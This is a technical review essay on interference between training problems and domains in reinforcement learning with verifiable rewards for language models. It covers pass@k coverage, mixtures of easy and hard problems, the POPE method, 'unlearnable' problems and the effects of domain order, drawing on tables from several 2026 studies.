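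SELF appears useful, but the results do not show why, because it changes both the choice of problems and the penalty. Zhou's method, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, makes nearly the opposite choice of problems and also raises coverage. It applies GRPO only to problems that the base model solves at least once in eight attempts. On harder problems, it just penalizes drift from the base model. On the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH, its pass@256 averaged 73.0% over three training runs, compared with 68.3% for GRPO. If the harm came mainly from training on easy problems, this method should not have helped. Both methods penalize moving away from the base model's answers, which may account for much of their benefit.

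### Whether other problems are to blame

The probability of an old correct answer can fall without the model becoming worse at solving the problem. The probabilities of all answers to a prompt sum to one, so an old correct answer can become less likely because a new correct one has become more likely.

Suppose the base model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.2 and by method B with probability 0.1. After training, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.90. Success has risen from 0.30 to 0.95. Two thirds of the base model's correct answers use method A, though, so their average log-probability changes by

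⅔ · ln(0.05/0.2) + ⅓ · ln(0.9/0.1) = −0.92 + 0.73 = −0.19,

which counts as negative interference. In general, for answers sampled from the base model, the average change since the start of training on any one problem is

ln(new success rate / old success rate) − D,

where D is the KL divergence from the old mix of correct answers to the new one. Here that is 1.15 − 1.34. D is never negative, so the signed influence can fall because the model solves the problem less often or because it solves it in fewer ways. On its own, it cannot tell the two apart.

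The design is better at ruling out a problem's own updates as the cause. Each batch contained 64 of about 40,000 training problems, or 0.16%, so nearly all of the average one-step change across the probe set must come from updates for other problems. The 500 updates used at most 32,000 problems, less than one pass through the data, so a typical problem appeared in at most one update and the rest were for other problems.

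The squared influence is harder to interpret because it can grow with no increase in alignment between gradients. Nguyen and colleagues take its growth as a sign that the gradients of different problems are becoming more alike and that the model increasingly fails to tell problems apart. However, a measured change in log-probability only sets a lower bound on the size of the overlap for a single pair of answers, and a real update adds up the effects of 512 answers. The squared influence also depends on gradient length. In a choice between two answers with separate scores, the gradient of an answer's log-probability has length √2 · (1 − π), which is 0.14 when the answer has probability 0.9 and 1.27 when it has probability 0.1. As old answers become less likely, their log-probabilities therefore become more sensitive to any update.

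The fall in coverage on the test benchmarks is the stronger evidence of interference. The models never trained on those problems, apart from any overlap between the datasets. If a model can no longer solve one of them, and the measurement is sound, updates for other problems must be responsible, which fits the definition of interference. This evidence also doesn't depend on how likely the model is to produce any particular old answer.

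It does not show which problems caused the damage. Training might push the model towards fewer and more confident answers on every problem. Performance would then fall on any problem whose correct answers were rare, even if no two problems needed conflicting solutions.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) defines the interference between two prompts as ∇p(x) · ∇p(x′), where p is the probability of success. Under this definition, a switch from one correct answer to another doesn't count as harm because it leaves p unchanged. The paper uses the definition to explain why training for pass@k can lower pass@1. The pass@k gradient multiplies each problem's weight by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 8, a problem with a success rate of 0.1 gets 61 times the weight of one with a success rate of 0.5. If the updates for such hard problems conflict with the rest, they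 harm performance on easier problems and average accuracy falls.

*Wrong the Same Way* separates the effect of a prompt's own updates from that of updates for other prompts. In its base models, 13% of the measured gradient overlaps were negative, so updates for one prompt mostly pushed other prompts in the same direction. This figure is for an exploit that works on only some prompts, and it may differ for honest solutions.

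*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies training without answer labels, in which the model rewards itself, for example for agreeing with its own majority answer. Such training often collapses. Removing the direction of change that all problems share prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The debate about RLVR lacks an experiment of this kind, and this result may not carry over, because a model that rewards its own errors is much more prone to collapse than one trained with a reliable checker.

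### The dispute over coverage

The wider argument began when Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning gives language models reasoning capacity beyond the base model. By Zhou's account, they found across several algorithms, model families and kinds of task that RLVR can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. Many researchers took this to mean that RLVR only concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce. *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, argued that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it attributes the reported shrinkage to too little reinforcement learning and overly specialized pretraining.

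Coverage, like average accuracy, can hide losses on some problems when the model gains on others. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after GRPO training, the model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve, but could solve 5.4% that the base model could not.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks which problems a model gains and loses the ability to solve over 20 passes through the MATH dataset's 7,500 training problems. It tests Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three benchmarks outside the training data, with 256 answers per problem. The trained model failed to solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved at least once, and solved 38 of the 265 that the base model had never solved.

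Some of the 152 losses are due to chance. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of yielding no correct answer in 256 attempts. Under the test that Yuan and colleagues used, five correct answers in one sample and none in the other would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Counting only problems with at least five correct answers in one sample and none in the other leaves 32 losses and three gains, so the losses are real, but far fewer than 152 are clear.

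Yuan and colleagues attribute the loss of coverage to overtraining. Once the model has answered a problem correctly in one of eight attempts, the problem's estimated pass@256 is practically 1, so further updates on it cannot increase coverage but still concentrate the policy. Between the fifth and twentieth passes over the training data, average pass@1 on two of the benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Restricting updates to problems with no correct answer in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, since coverage in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues fell within a single pass over the data.

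Zhou finds the losses on problems that the base model solves less than 10% of the time but can usually solve with many attempts. A group of eight answers to such a problem often contains no correct one to learn from, and updates for easier problems may make correct answers even rarer before one appears. On a test set of 3,000 problems, Zhou reports that GRPO lowered pass@256 by 39 points on problems of this kind. The model never trained on the test problems, so a lack of correct answers to them during training cannot explain the drop. It must have come from training on other problems, which changed the shared weights.

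The size of Zhou's effect is uncertain. On the full Omni-MATH test set, pass@256 fell only from 69.1% to 68.3%, and on MATH500 it rose from 96.2% to 97.2%. The appendix also gives inconsistent counts of lost problems, with an average of 201 overall but 654 in the hard group alone.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) is the most careful test of the claim. A crossover occurs when the trained model is ahead at small k and behind at large k. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars cannot establish a crossover. Yang required simultaneous evidence of a gain at small k and a loss at large k on the same problems. Nine public models were tested, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. One met this standard, but only narrowly, and none did after a correction for multiple tests. Four of the nine had been leading examples in the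 original argument for shrinkage.

The token limit can affect whether a crossover appears. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 31% of its answers and its trained version in 12%. The trained model showed no crossover at that limit but a well-supported one at 32,000 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues allowed their Qwen models only 3,072 tokens, so their coverage figures partly depend on how long each model's answers were.

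With 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang found the following.

| Trained model | Result at large k |
|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Falls behind its base at some k between 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | Falls behind its base at some k between 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | No supported loss |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | No supported loss |

Prolonged training did not protect ProRL's own model on these problems. But the two 7B results count against the claim that RLVR always shrinks coverage. They also appear to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' report that interference was worse in their 7B model than in their 1.5B model, although the models had different starting points and training.

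Yang also trained models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the same base model Nguyen and colleagues used. On 3,000 new problems, all four GRPO versions, including one with a weak KL penalty, fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout. It shared its weights between problems just as widely, so sharing alone does not cause the loss. Supervised training may also have supplied solutions the model would not have found by itself, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of on-policy sampling.

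Performance on hard problems improved on average, and the entire deficit at large k came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve. On each of these, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, which was often the base model's most common mistake. It still failed most of them when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL's model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Splitting the attempts into halves gave the same result, so chance does not explain the difference. This fits the idea that a likely wrong answer can crowd out a rare correct one, but not the simplest winner-take-all account, in which a problem's initial success rate determines whether the model learns to solve it. The outcome depends on both the problem's initial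 difficulty and something else about it, perhaps which other problems' updates affect it.

### Training on one problem at a time

Training a model on only one problem makes that problem's influence on others easier to see, because any change on the others must come from it. In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept images and text, on three problems in sequence. Each update used 16 answers to a single problem.

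The 8B model learned the first problem, lost some of its ability to solve it while learning the second, and then learned the third. The second and third problems were variants of one question about the volume of a prism. By the end, the model solved four variants in all 64 of its attempts. The researchers then trained it on the first problem again.

| Updates on the first problem | First problem | Four related variants |
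|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11/16 | 64/64 |
| 25 | 10/16 | 22/64 |
| 125 | 16/16 | 24/64 |
| 200 | 16/16 | 23/64 |

Relearning one problem reduced a model's score on a family of problems it had already mastered from 64 correct answers to 23. These figures count every correct answer, so a switch to new correct answers cannot explain the drop, which is also much too large to be sampling noise. Cui and colleagues call this effect reverse interference.

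Nearly all of the damage had occurred by the 25th update, when the model was no better at the first problem than before, so mastering that problem cannot have caused it. The model seems instead to have rapidly lost the gains from recent training. The original model had solved the second problem in 5 of 16 attempts and the third in 4, and accuracy on the family returned to roughly that level. Average accuracy on MATH500 and WE-MATH, a benchmark of visual mathematics, fell much less, from 80.2% to 78.5%. This was one run on one problem, without the thousands of other problems that would normally help to limit changes to the weights.

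Earlier stages of the same study show that a single problem's influence can be unpredictable. Each row below covers 700 updates on one problem.

| Model | Trained problem | Untrained problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, training on the first | 11/16 → 16/16 | Second: 1/16 → 13/16; third: 2/16 → 3/16 |
| 4B, training on the first | 5/16 → 0/16 | Second: 11/16 → 0/16; third: 3/16 → 16/16 |
| 8B, training on the second | 5/16 → 16/16 | First: 16/16 → 8/16; third: 2/16 → 12/16 |

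In every model, success rose substantially on at least one untrained problem, so a model can also learn to solve problems it has never practised through the same sharing that erased the ability to solve the prism problems. By the end, the 4B model failed all 16 attempts at the problem it was training on. Training on a problem can therefore destroy the ability to solve it, and a fall in success on a training problem is not by itself evidence of interference from other problems.

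## Easy problems, hard problems and what to train on

Training a model on one problem can help it solve some other problems and make it fail at others it could solve before. Trainers normally use thousands of problems at once, so they have to decide how difficult these should be. Easy problems produce plenty of correct answers to learn from, and the skills they teach might carry over to harder ones. But if the updates from easy and hard problems conflict, training on easy problems could limit progress on hard ones, and giving hard problems more weight could worsen performance on easy ones.

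### Mixing easy problems with hard ones

*POPE* trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 256 hard problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts. It then trained the model on the same problems mixed with either 256 easy ones, which the model solved about 30% of the time, or 256 still easier ones, which the model solved about 60% of the time.

A model can fail a problem 128 times in a row and still be able to solve it occasionally. If its true success rate is 0.5%, it will fail all 128 attempts 53% of the time. But in training, a group of eight answers to such a problem contains a correct one only about 4% of the time, so the model rarely gets any learning signal from it.

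When the mixture included easy problems, the model solved more of the hard ones early in training, but then levelled off at fewer than it solved when trained on hard problems alone. It solved even fewer hard problems when the mixture included the problems with a 60% success rate. The table gives pass@1 and then pass@16, in per cent, for the hard training problems and two mathematics competitions.

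| Training problems | Hard set | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.6 / 7.4 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 29.1 / 53.0 |
| 256 hard | 13.6 / 32.9 | 49.6 / 81.4 | 31.0 / 63.8 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2 / 23.8 | 57.2 / 82.5 | 37.2 / 62.8 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2 / 25.1 | 61.9 / 83.8 | 37.0 / 60.1 |

Training on easy problems hurt performance on the hard set but clearly improved it on AIME, whose problems are closer to them in difficulty. Increasing the number of easy problems from 256 to 1,000 cut pass@1 on the hard set by almost three quarters but hardly changed pass@16, so the model could still solve about as many hard problems within 16 attempts, but much less reliably.

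Part of the harm may come from less practice on hard problems. If all the runs had the same number of steps, each hard problem got half as many attempts in the first mixture and a fifth as many in the second. But less practice should only slow learning, and the mixed run stopped improving at a point where the hard-only run was still improving.

The gap in difficulty might also explain why the easy problems did not help. Huang and colleagues found that a large jump in sequence length causes a plateau, and they saw similar delays when they trained models to multiply numbers of a few widely spaced lengths. *POPE*'s mixtures have such a gap, between problems the model almost never solves and problems it solves 30% of the time. But the gap does not explain why the model ended up worse with the easy problems than without them.

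A smaller experiment used one hard problem and one easy one. The researchers chose an easy problem whose text was either very similar to the hard one's or very different, and matched the two easy problems for initial difficulty. When the model trained on the hard problem alone, it often earned no reward until one lucky success, after which it learned quickly. Adding the easy problem with very different text made it learn the hard one much more slowly. The easy problem with similar text did less harm, but the paper is inconsistent about how much less. According to the main text, the model learned slightly faster than with the hard problem alone, but according to a figure caption, it took many more steps.

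Both easy problems had the same share of training, so reduced practice cannot explain the difference between them. This makes the small experiment better evidence of interference than the large one. But the time to the first lucky success has a standard deviation about as large as its mean, so a reliable comparison would need many repeated runs.

The researchers attribute these results to ray interference, but they did not measure the gradients of the easy and hard problems, so the evidence comes from learning curves. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, describes a typical training run in which the share of problems with no correct answer in 16 attempts fell and then rose, while the share that the model solved every time kept growing. After about 150 steps, the model could no longer solve some problems that it could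 solve before training.

### Starting from part of a solution

The paper's remedy, also called POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), gives the model the beginning of a known solution. For each hard problem, the researchers tried opening sections of different lengths and kept the shortest one from which the model reached the right answer at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model on an equal mixture of the original problems and versions that included the opening and an instruction to build on it. The model earned rewards only for its own continuation and was not trained to write the opening.

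The next table shows the results in the same format. The scores on the hard set are for the original problems, without any help.

| Training problems | Hard set | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard, with openings | 15.5 / 42.5 | 53.1 / 82.6 | 37.8 / 67.5 |
| The same, plus 256 easy | 14.3 / 38.9 | 58.8 / 83.9 | 38.1 / 67.2 |
| The same, plus 1,000 easy | 14.0 / 36.4 | 62.0 / 84.3 | 40.5 / 70.4 |

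Adding 1,000 easy problems lowered pass@1 on the hard set by 1.5 points with openings, compared with 11.3 points without openings. The model trained with openings also kept the benefit of the easy problems on AIME. On HMMT, which is harder, the version with openings and 1,000 easy problems had the best scores.

The method resembles the Atari restart experiment by Fedus and colleagues, except that a single set of weights learns from both starting points. Its success suggests that the lack of a learning signal is a large part of the obstacle, and that easy problems do much less damage once the model produces some correct answers to the hard ones.

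To explain why practice with an opening also helps when the opening is absent, the researchers suggest that the model often restates and rechecks the given steps, which brings it close to lines of reasoning it could reach by itself. They instructed it not to repeat any of the opening to test this. It then solved more problems with the opening but did worse without it, as they had predicted.

Other remedies failed. Rewarding more varied output made the model's text increasingly random without making more hard problems solvable. Training the model to imitate complete human solutions gave a pass@1 of 2.0% on the hard set, and training it to imitate their openings followed by its own successful continuations gave 5.1%. Both are well below the 13.6% from ordinary reinforcement learning on the hard problems alone.

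### How training for pass@k favours hard problems

Trainers can also give hard problems more influence by changing the objective. Ordinary training maximizes the average success rate p, while pass@k training maximizes average pass@k. For a single problem, the chain rule gives

∇[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p.

The pass@k gradient for a problem is therefore its ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. This weight is never negative, so a small, exact pass@k step for one problem never makes the model less likely to solve that problem.

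A problem's influence depends on both its weight and ∇p, which also varies with p. In the two-context bandit, the length of ∇p is proportional to p(1 − p). The table combines the weight and this length for k = 8.

| Success rate p | Weight, 8(1 − p)⁷ | Ordinary influence, p(1 − p) | Influence under pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7.5 | 0.0099 | 0.074 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
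| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000008 | 0.09 | 0.00000007 |

In this model, problems with a success rate of 1/(k + 1), or about 11% for k = 8, have the most influence. Problems that the policy already solves reliably have almost no influence, and those it never solves have none.

This helps explain why pass@k training did not work in *POPE*, where a larger k reduced both the average reward and the number of hard problems solved. *POPE* adds that its pass@k method also rewards wrong answers in a group that contains a correct one. With eight answers, one of them correct, and k = 4, the correct answer gets 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.21. With k = 8, all eight get 1, so subtracting the group's mean leaves each with zero.

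### When favouring hard problems lowers pass@1

If pass@k training never pushes down the success rate of the problem it is training on, a fall in average pass@1 needs another explanation. To show how interference between problems can cause it, Barakat and colleagues define the agreement score of a problem x as

a(x) = ∇p(x) · ∇J₁,

where J₁ is average pass@1. A small step that improves a problem with a negative score lowers the average. If Jₖ is average pass@k and w(x) is the pass@k weight, then

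∇Jₖ · ∇J₁ = E[w(x) a(x)].

When this weighted average is negative, a small gradient step on pass@k lowers average pass@1. The unweighted average of a(x) is the squared length of ∇J₁, which cannot be negative, so the two objectives conflict only if some problems have negative a(x) and pass@k gives them enough extra weight to make the average negative.

The two-context bandit shows how this can happen. Its contexts have success rates of 0.5 and 0.1, and their agreement scores are proportional to their ordinary rates of change, which are +0.1025 and −0.0063. The pass@8 weights are 0.0625 and 3.83, so the weighted sum is 0.0064 − 0.0241 = −0.018.

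| Objective | Context 1 (success 0.5) | Context 2 (success 0.1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (pass@1) | +0.103 | −0.006 | +0.096 |
| pass@8 | −0.078 | +0.061 | −0.018 |

Unlike ordinary training, pass@8 training improves performance in the harder context, but it reduces performance in the easier one by a larger amount. At these success rates, the net change becomes negative once k reaches 6.

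Barakat and colleagues prove that a pass@k step raises pass@k and lowers pass@1 under three conditions. First, some problems must have agreement scores of −m or lower, for some positive m. Second, m times the total pass@k weight on these problems must exceed B times the total weight on all other problems, where B is an upper bound on the squared length of any problem's gradient. Third, the step must be small enough. The second condition uses a worst-case bound, so a conflict can occur even when that condition isn't met.

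They also give a value of k beyond which the conflict is certain, but only if every strongly conflicting problem is harder than every other problem. They acknowledge that this may not hold. The theorem covers only one step, after which the weights and agreement scores change.

The first experiment measured gradients for competition mathematics problems in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The 8B model's sample had 86 problems with success rates below 10% and 464 with rates above 85%. Most of the hard problems had negative agreement scores, and most of the easy ones had positive ones. The pass@k and pass@1 gradients pointed in opposing directions in both models.

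The researchers excluded all problems of medium difficulty, which normally contribute most to the pass@1 gradient and receive some weight under pass@k. They also measured gradients only in the models' final hidden layer. The experiment therefore shows that the conflict can occur between very hard and very easy problems, but not how common it is in an ordinary training set.

The second experiment is more convincing. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 on 2,000 problems and tested it on 500 others, using 32 answers per problem. Over five runs, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, but pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine between the two gradients on the test problems was +0.03 before training, negative after 125 steps, and −0.25 at the end.

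The conflict therefore developed during training. The fall in pass@1 was too consistent over five runs to be noise, and the model was never trained on the test problems, so updates for other problems must have caused it. No matching run was trained for pass@1, so some of the fall could come from features of the training other than its objective. The experiment also covers only one small model, one benchmark and one value of k.

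Two easy problems can also conflict. Barakat and colleagues found negative gradient products for 5.6% of the pairs of programming problems in HumanEval, using a 1.5B Qwen model, and for 23.3% of the pairs in a sample of 60 from MBPP, using an 8B Llama model. Most of the strongest conflicts were between two problems that the models already solved at least 80% of the time. Pass@k training gives such problems little weight, so these conflicts would matter more under ordinary training.

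### Hard problems that produce correct answers but improve little

Both explanations so far assume that the model could learn a hard problem if it received enough signal and other problems did not interfere. Chen, He and Zhao (2026) question this in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*. They trained models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and examined hard problems, defined as those with an initial success rate below 10%. They called a hard problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct answer during training but its success rate was still below 10% at the end. Depending on the model, 17% to 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable in all three training runs.

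The researchers first tested whether too few correct answers explained the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems. They made every group contain one correct answer and seven wrong ones, reusing earlier correct answers where necessary, but the gap remained. Relaxing the limits on policy changes and supervised training on correct answers from a larger model did not help either.

They also tested for interference. If a correct answer shares important steps with wrong ones, training against the wrong answers could cancel the benefit of reinforcing the correct one. They compared the gradients of correct and wrong answers within each hard problem and found them closely aligned at first. During training, the gradients came to oppose each other on learnable problems but stayed aligned on unlearnable ones. When they compared correct answers with wrong answers from the whole training set, they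 found no clear difference between the two groups of problems. They concluded that there was little interference.

This conclusion depends on whether each gradient includes the answer's advantage, which is negative for a wrong answer. If it does, Chen and colleagues are right to treat a negative cosine as evidence of interference. But if the gradients only describe how to make each answer more likely, a positive cosine is the harmful case, because an update against the wrong answer also makes the correct one less likely. Correct and wrong answers to the same problem usually share many steps, so the close alignment of their gradients at the start suggests that the advantage is left out. The lasting alignment on unlearnable problems would then be evidence of interference within a problem.

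Under either interpretation, the test does not measure the interference described in *POPE* or in the pass@k theory. The expected gradient ∇p(x) is the success rate multiplied by the average log-probability gradient of the *correct* answers to x. Two problems therefore conflict only through their correct answers, whereas this test compared correct answers with wrong ones.

Another experiment in the paper comes much closer. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of 100 problems per group, averaged the gradients of the correct answers to each problem, and calculated the cosine similarity between these averages. Apart from how it averages over tokens, this is the cosine version of the gradient product that Barakat and colleagues use. Easy problems had similar gradients to each other, but unlearnable problems had much lower similarity to every group, including their own. Low similarity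 means that training on the rest of the data does little to help a problem, but only a negative value would mean that the training harms it.

Another run is better evidence that easy problems were not the obstacle. When the researchers trained on the unlearnable problems alone, with 64 answers per group, the average reward still did not improve meaningfully. In *POPE*, by contrast, pass@1 on the hard problems rose from 0.6% to 13.6% when the model trained on them alone.

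Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to flawed internal representations of the problems. Extra problems that used the same strategy, or that covered individual steps of the solution, were of limited help, even though the model learned the steps well. However, their analysis of the answers suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the model often reached the right number on unlearnable problems by faulty reasoning. In one example, it found the correct volume of a solid after treating part of it as a square with negative coordinates. Rewarding a lucky answer teaches the model nothing that would help it solve the problem again, and the resulting gradient would have little in common with gradients from sound solutions.

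A replication gives reason to doubt that these problems are unlearnable, because the model did learn from them, though slowly. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, trained the same 0.5B model five times, with a shorter limit on its answers. In one analysis, reward on the supposedly unlearnable problems rose by 4.2 points per 100 steps, compared with 11.2 for learnable ones. When the researchers retested the saved models, success on the unlearnable problems had risen by at least 12 points in every run.

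The "unlearnable" label was also unstable, as Chakma and colleagues obtained between 74 and 228 such problems from the same candidates, depending on how they combined the five runs. They also found that part of the difference in gradient similarity was a statistical artefact. Hard problems produce fewer correct answers, so their average gradients contain more noise, which lowers the cosine similarity. Similarity was 2.3 times as high for easy problems as for unlearnable ones in the original comparison, but only 1.5 times as high with equal numbers of correct answers. A real difference remains, but its cause is unclear.

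### What happens to the problems left out

The effect of training on problems of a certain difficulty depends partly on what happens to the problems left out. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied this first with handwritten digits and then with language models. They trained a network on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then continued with GRPO. Training mainly on the common digits reduced coverage. Training mainly on the rare ones increased it at first, but coverage later fell as the network forgot the common digits. A network that started GRPO from random weights did not lose coverage, so the loss depended on what the network had learned in the first stage. They report a similar trade-off in language models, where training on hard problems most expanded the range of problems a model could solve, but long training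 on them caused forgetting on easier ones.

*POPE*'s hard-only run did not show this harm, since scores on both competitions rose at least slightly. But average scores can hide losses on individual problems, and a longer run might have caused more forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that validation accuracy dropped when they added unlearnable problems to the training of a model that had already learned the others. In very long runs, reward on some unlearnable problems suddenly rose while validation performance fell, which suggests that the model was memorizing those problems and losing more general skills.

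Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 120 steps and tracked 1,000 separate questions, which they had sorted into four levels by how often the model solved them in eight attempts. Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy at every level but gave only small gains on questions the model had never solved. Supervised training helped more with those questions but made the model worse at some it could already answer.

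These results suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning does not necessarily reduce average performance on hard questions, even when it doesn't improve it much. They also show a drawback of teaching hard problems by imitation. Ma and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning for most of the training and imitation only for problems where the model had failed every attempt. This combination reached an average accuracy of 52.6% across six benchmarks, higher than either method alone.

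Imitation worked much better here than in *POPE*, probably because the solutions were of a different kind. DeepSeek-R1's solutions contain long chains of reasoning similar to those a language model learns to write, while the solutions in *POPE* were short and in a different style. The starting models also differed, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct may have had more reasoning ability to lose.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) may explain some of these effects. The study trained models on one problem at a time and tracked internal features associated with reasoning. Easy problems strengthened features for short calculations, while medium and hard problems weakened them. Hard problems strengthened features for wordy connecting phrases. Training at one level of difficulty can therefore undo changes made at another, but changes in internal features are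 only indirect evidence about accuracy.

### Choosing a training set

The three main studies appear to disagree about whether hard problems suffer from interference, but they studied different problems and measured different effects.

| Study | What counts as hard | Evidence about interference |
|---|---|---|
| *POPE* | No correct answer in 128 attempts | Learning curves with and without easy problems |
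| Barakat and colleagues | Success rate below 5% to 15% in the gradient tests | Gradient products and pass@1 on test problems |
| Chen and colleagues | Initial success below 10%, with a correct answer during training | Gradient cosines and reward for each group |

*POPE* and the pass@k theory are compatible. If two problems conflict, each harms the other, and the one with more influence on the update does more harm. In ordinary training, easy and medium problems have more influence than very hard ones. Pass@k training reverses this for hard problems that the model occasionally solves.

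The studies disagree more directly about gradients. Barakat and colleagues found that hard problems tended to oppose the average gradient, while the similarities in the unlearnability study were low but apparently positive on average. The first study left out medium problems, which could explain some of the difference. The stage of training may also matter, since the cosine in the pass@8 experiment started slightly positive and later became negative, and the unlearnability study measured similarity only before training and at step 50. The models also differed in size and previous training. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

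Training on the hard problems alone is a useful first test. If the model learns them alone but not in a mixture, as in *POPE*, the trainer can sample more attempts at them or supply the beginnings of solutions. If the model fails to learn them even alone, removing easy problems will not help. The trainer should then check whether the occasional correct answers come from sound reasoning, and may need to teach the missing knowledge before reinforcement learning.

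Changing the weights is useful only between these extremes. If the model produces no correct answers to a problem, a larger weight has nothing to amplify. If it produces a few, a moderate k can direct more learning to that problem. The trainer should still track pass@1 on a separate set that includes easy problems, because performance on them could fall while average pass@k rises. Barakat and colleagues suggest limiting the largest weights or reducing the weight of problems that conflict with the average, but they have not tested either method in full training.

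The evidence does not support dropping all easy problems from training. SELF improved coverage after leaving out problems the model already solved, but it also changed the KL penalty, which may account for some of the gain. In *POPE*, adding 1,000 easy problems to the hard ones raised pass@1 on AIME by 12 points. The right mixture depends on whether the aim is to solve new kinds of problems or to solve familiar ones more reliably.

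Any rule based on difficulty also needs accurate measurements of difficulty. Chakma and colleagues repeatedly tested the same problems and labelled each one as hard or not. With 8 to 16 answers per problem, the sets of hard problems from different tests overlapped by only 63% to 73%. They estimate that a 90% overlap would take about 242 answers per problem. Difficulty also depends on the model. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), switching from GPT-5-nano to gpt-oss-120b changed whether a problem was never, sometimes or always solved for 32% of about 15,000 problems. A trainer who sorts problems once, using a few answers from another model, will therefore misclassify many of them, and even accurate labels will become outdated as the model learns.

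## Interference between domains such as mathematics, code and chat

Developers of general-purpose language models usually divide training into domains such as mathematics, code and chat. They can train on these one after another or mix them in every batch. In sequential training, hundreds of consecutive updates come from one domain and no training maintains performance in the others, much as when the DQN agent moved to the second room. In mixed training, every update is a compromise between domains. Developers know which domain each prompt belongs to, so they can compare one average gradient per domain instead of thousands of separate gradients, and can change each domain's share of the batch.

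The rewards may also differ in kind, because chat usually needs a reward model (a second network that scores answers) instead of an automatic check. One domain can dominate the updates simply because its gradients are larger. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025), the squared gradients for arithmetic were up to 33 times larger than those for other tasks, although the model made little further progress in arithmetic after early training.

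### The order of training

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems from each of four domains: mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. When they trained on one domain at a time, the domains affected each other very unevenly. Training on any of the four raised accuracy on MATH500 by 18 to 26 points. Accuracy on the logic test reached 98% after training on logic, but at most 33% after training on any other domain.

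Some of this transfer may come from learning to give answers in the right form. The untrained model scored about 10% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question. Training on mathematics raised the score to 20%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing.

The researchers then trained on pairs of domains in both orders. The effect was largest for mathematics and science.

| Training | Mathematics | Science |
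|---|---|---|
| That domain alone | 82.8 | 38.3 |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 |

Training on science before mathematics left the model worse at both. The 12.9-point drop in science is due to forgetting. The model also lost 5 points in mathematics, which it learned last and so could not have forgotten. The earlier training on science must have made mathematics harder to learn.

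With three domains, the best training order (logic, mathematics, science) gave an average accuracy of 70.0%, and the worst (science, mathematics, logic) gave 56.3%. In the worst order, accuracy on logic was only 63.8% even though logic came last, compared with 88.1% when the model trained on logic alone. Mixing the three domains gave an average of 71.9%, slightly more than the 69.7% that three separate models averaged on their own domains.

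Differences of a few points may not be reliable, because the logic-only model scored 98% in tests during training but 88% in the final evaluation. That 10-point gap is larger than the 7 points that mixing appeared to add in logic. The large order effects are harder to dismiss, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain them. The cause could be what the model had seen in pretraining, overlapping knowledge, or the dynamics of GRPO.

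### Forgetting the first domain and failing to learn the second

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of loss separately in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on one domain for two epochs, then on the other for two epochs.

| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
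| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |

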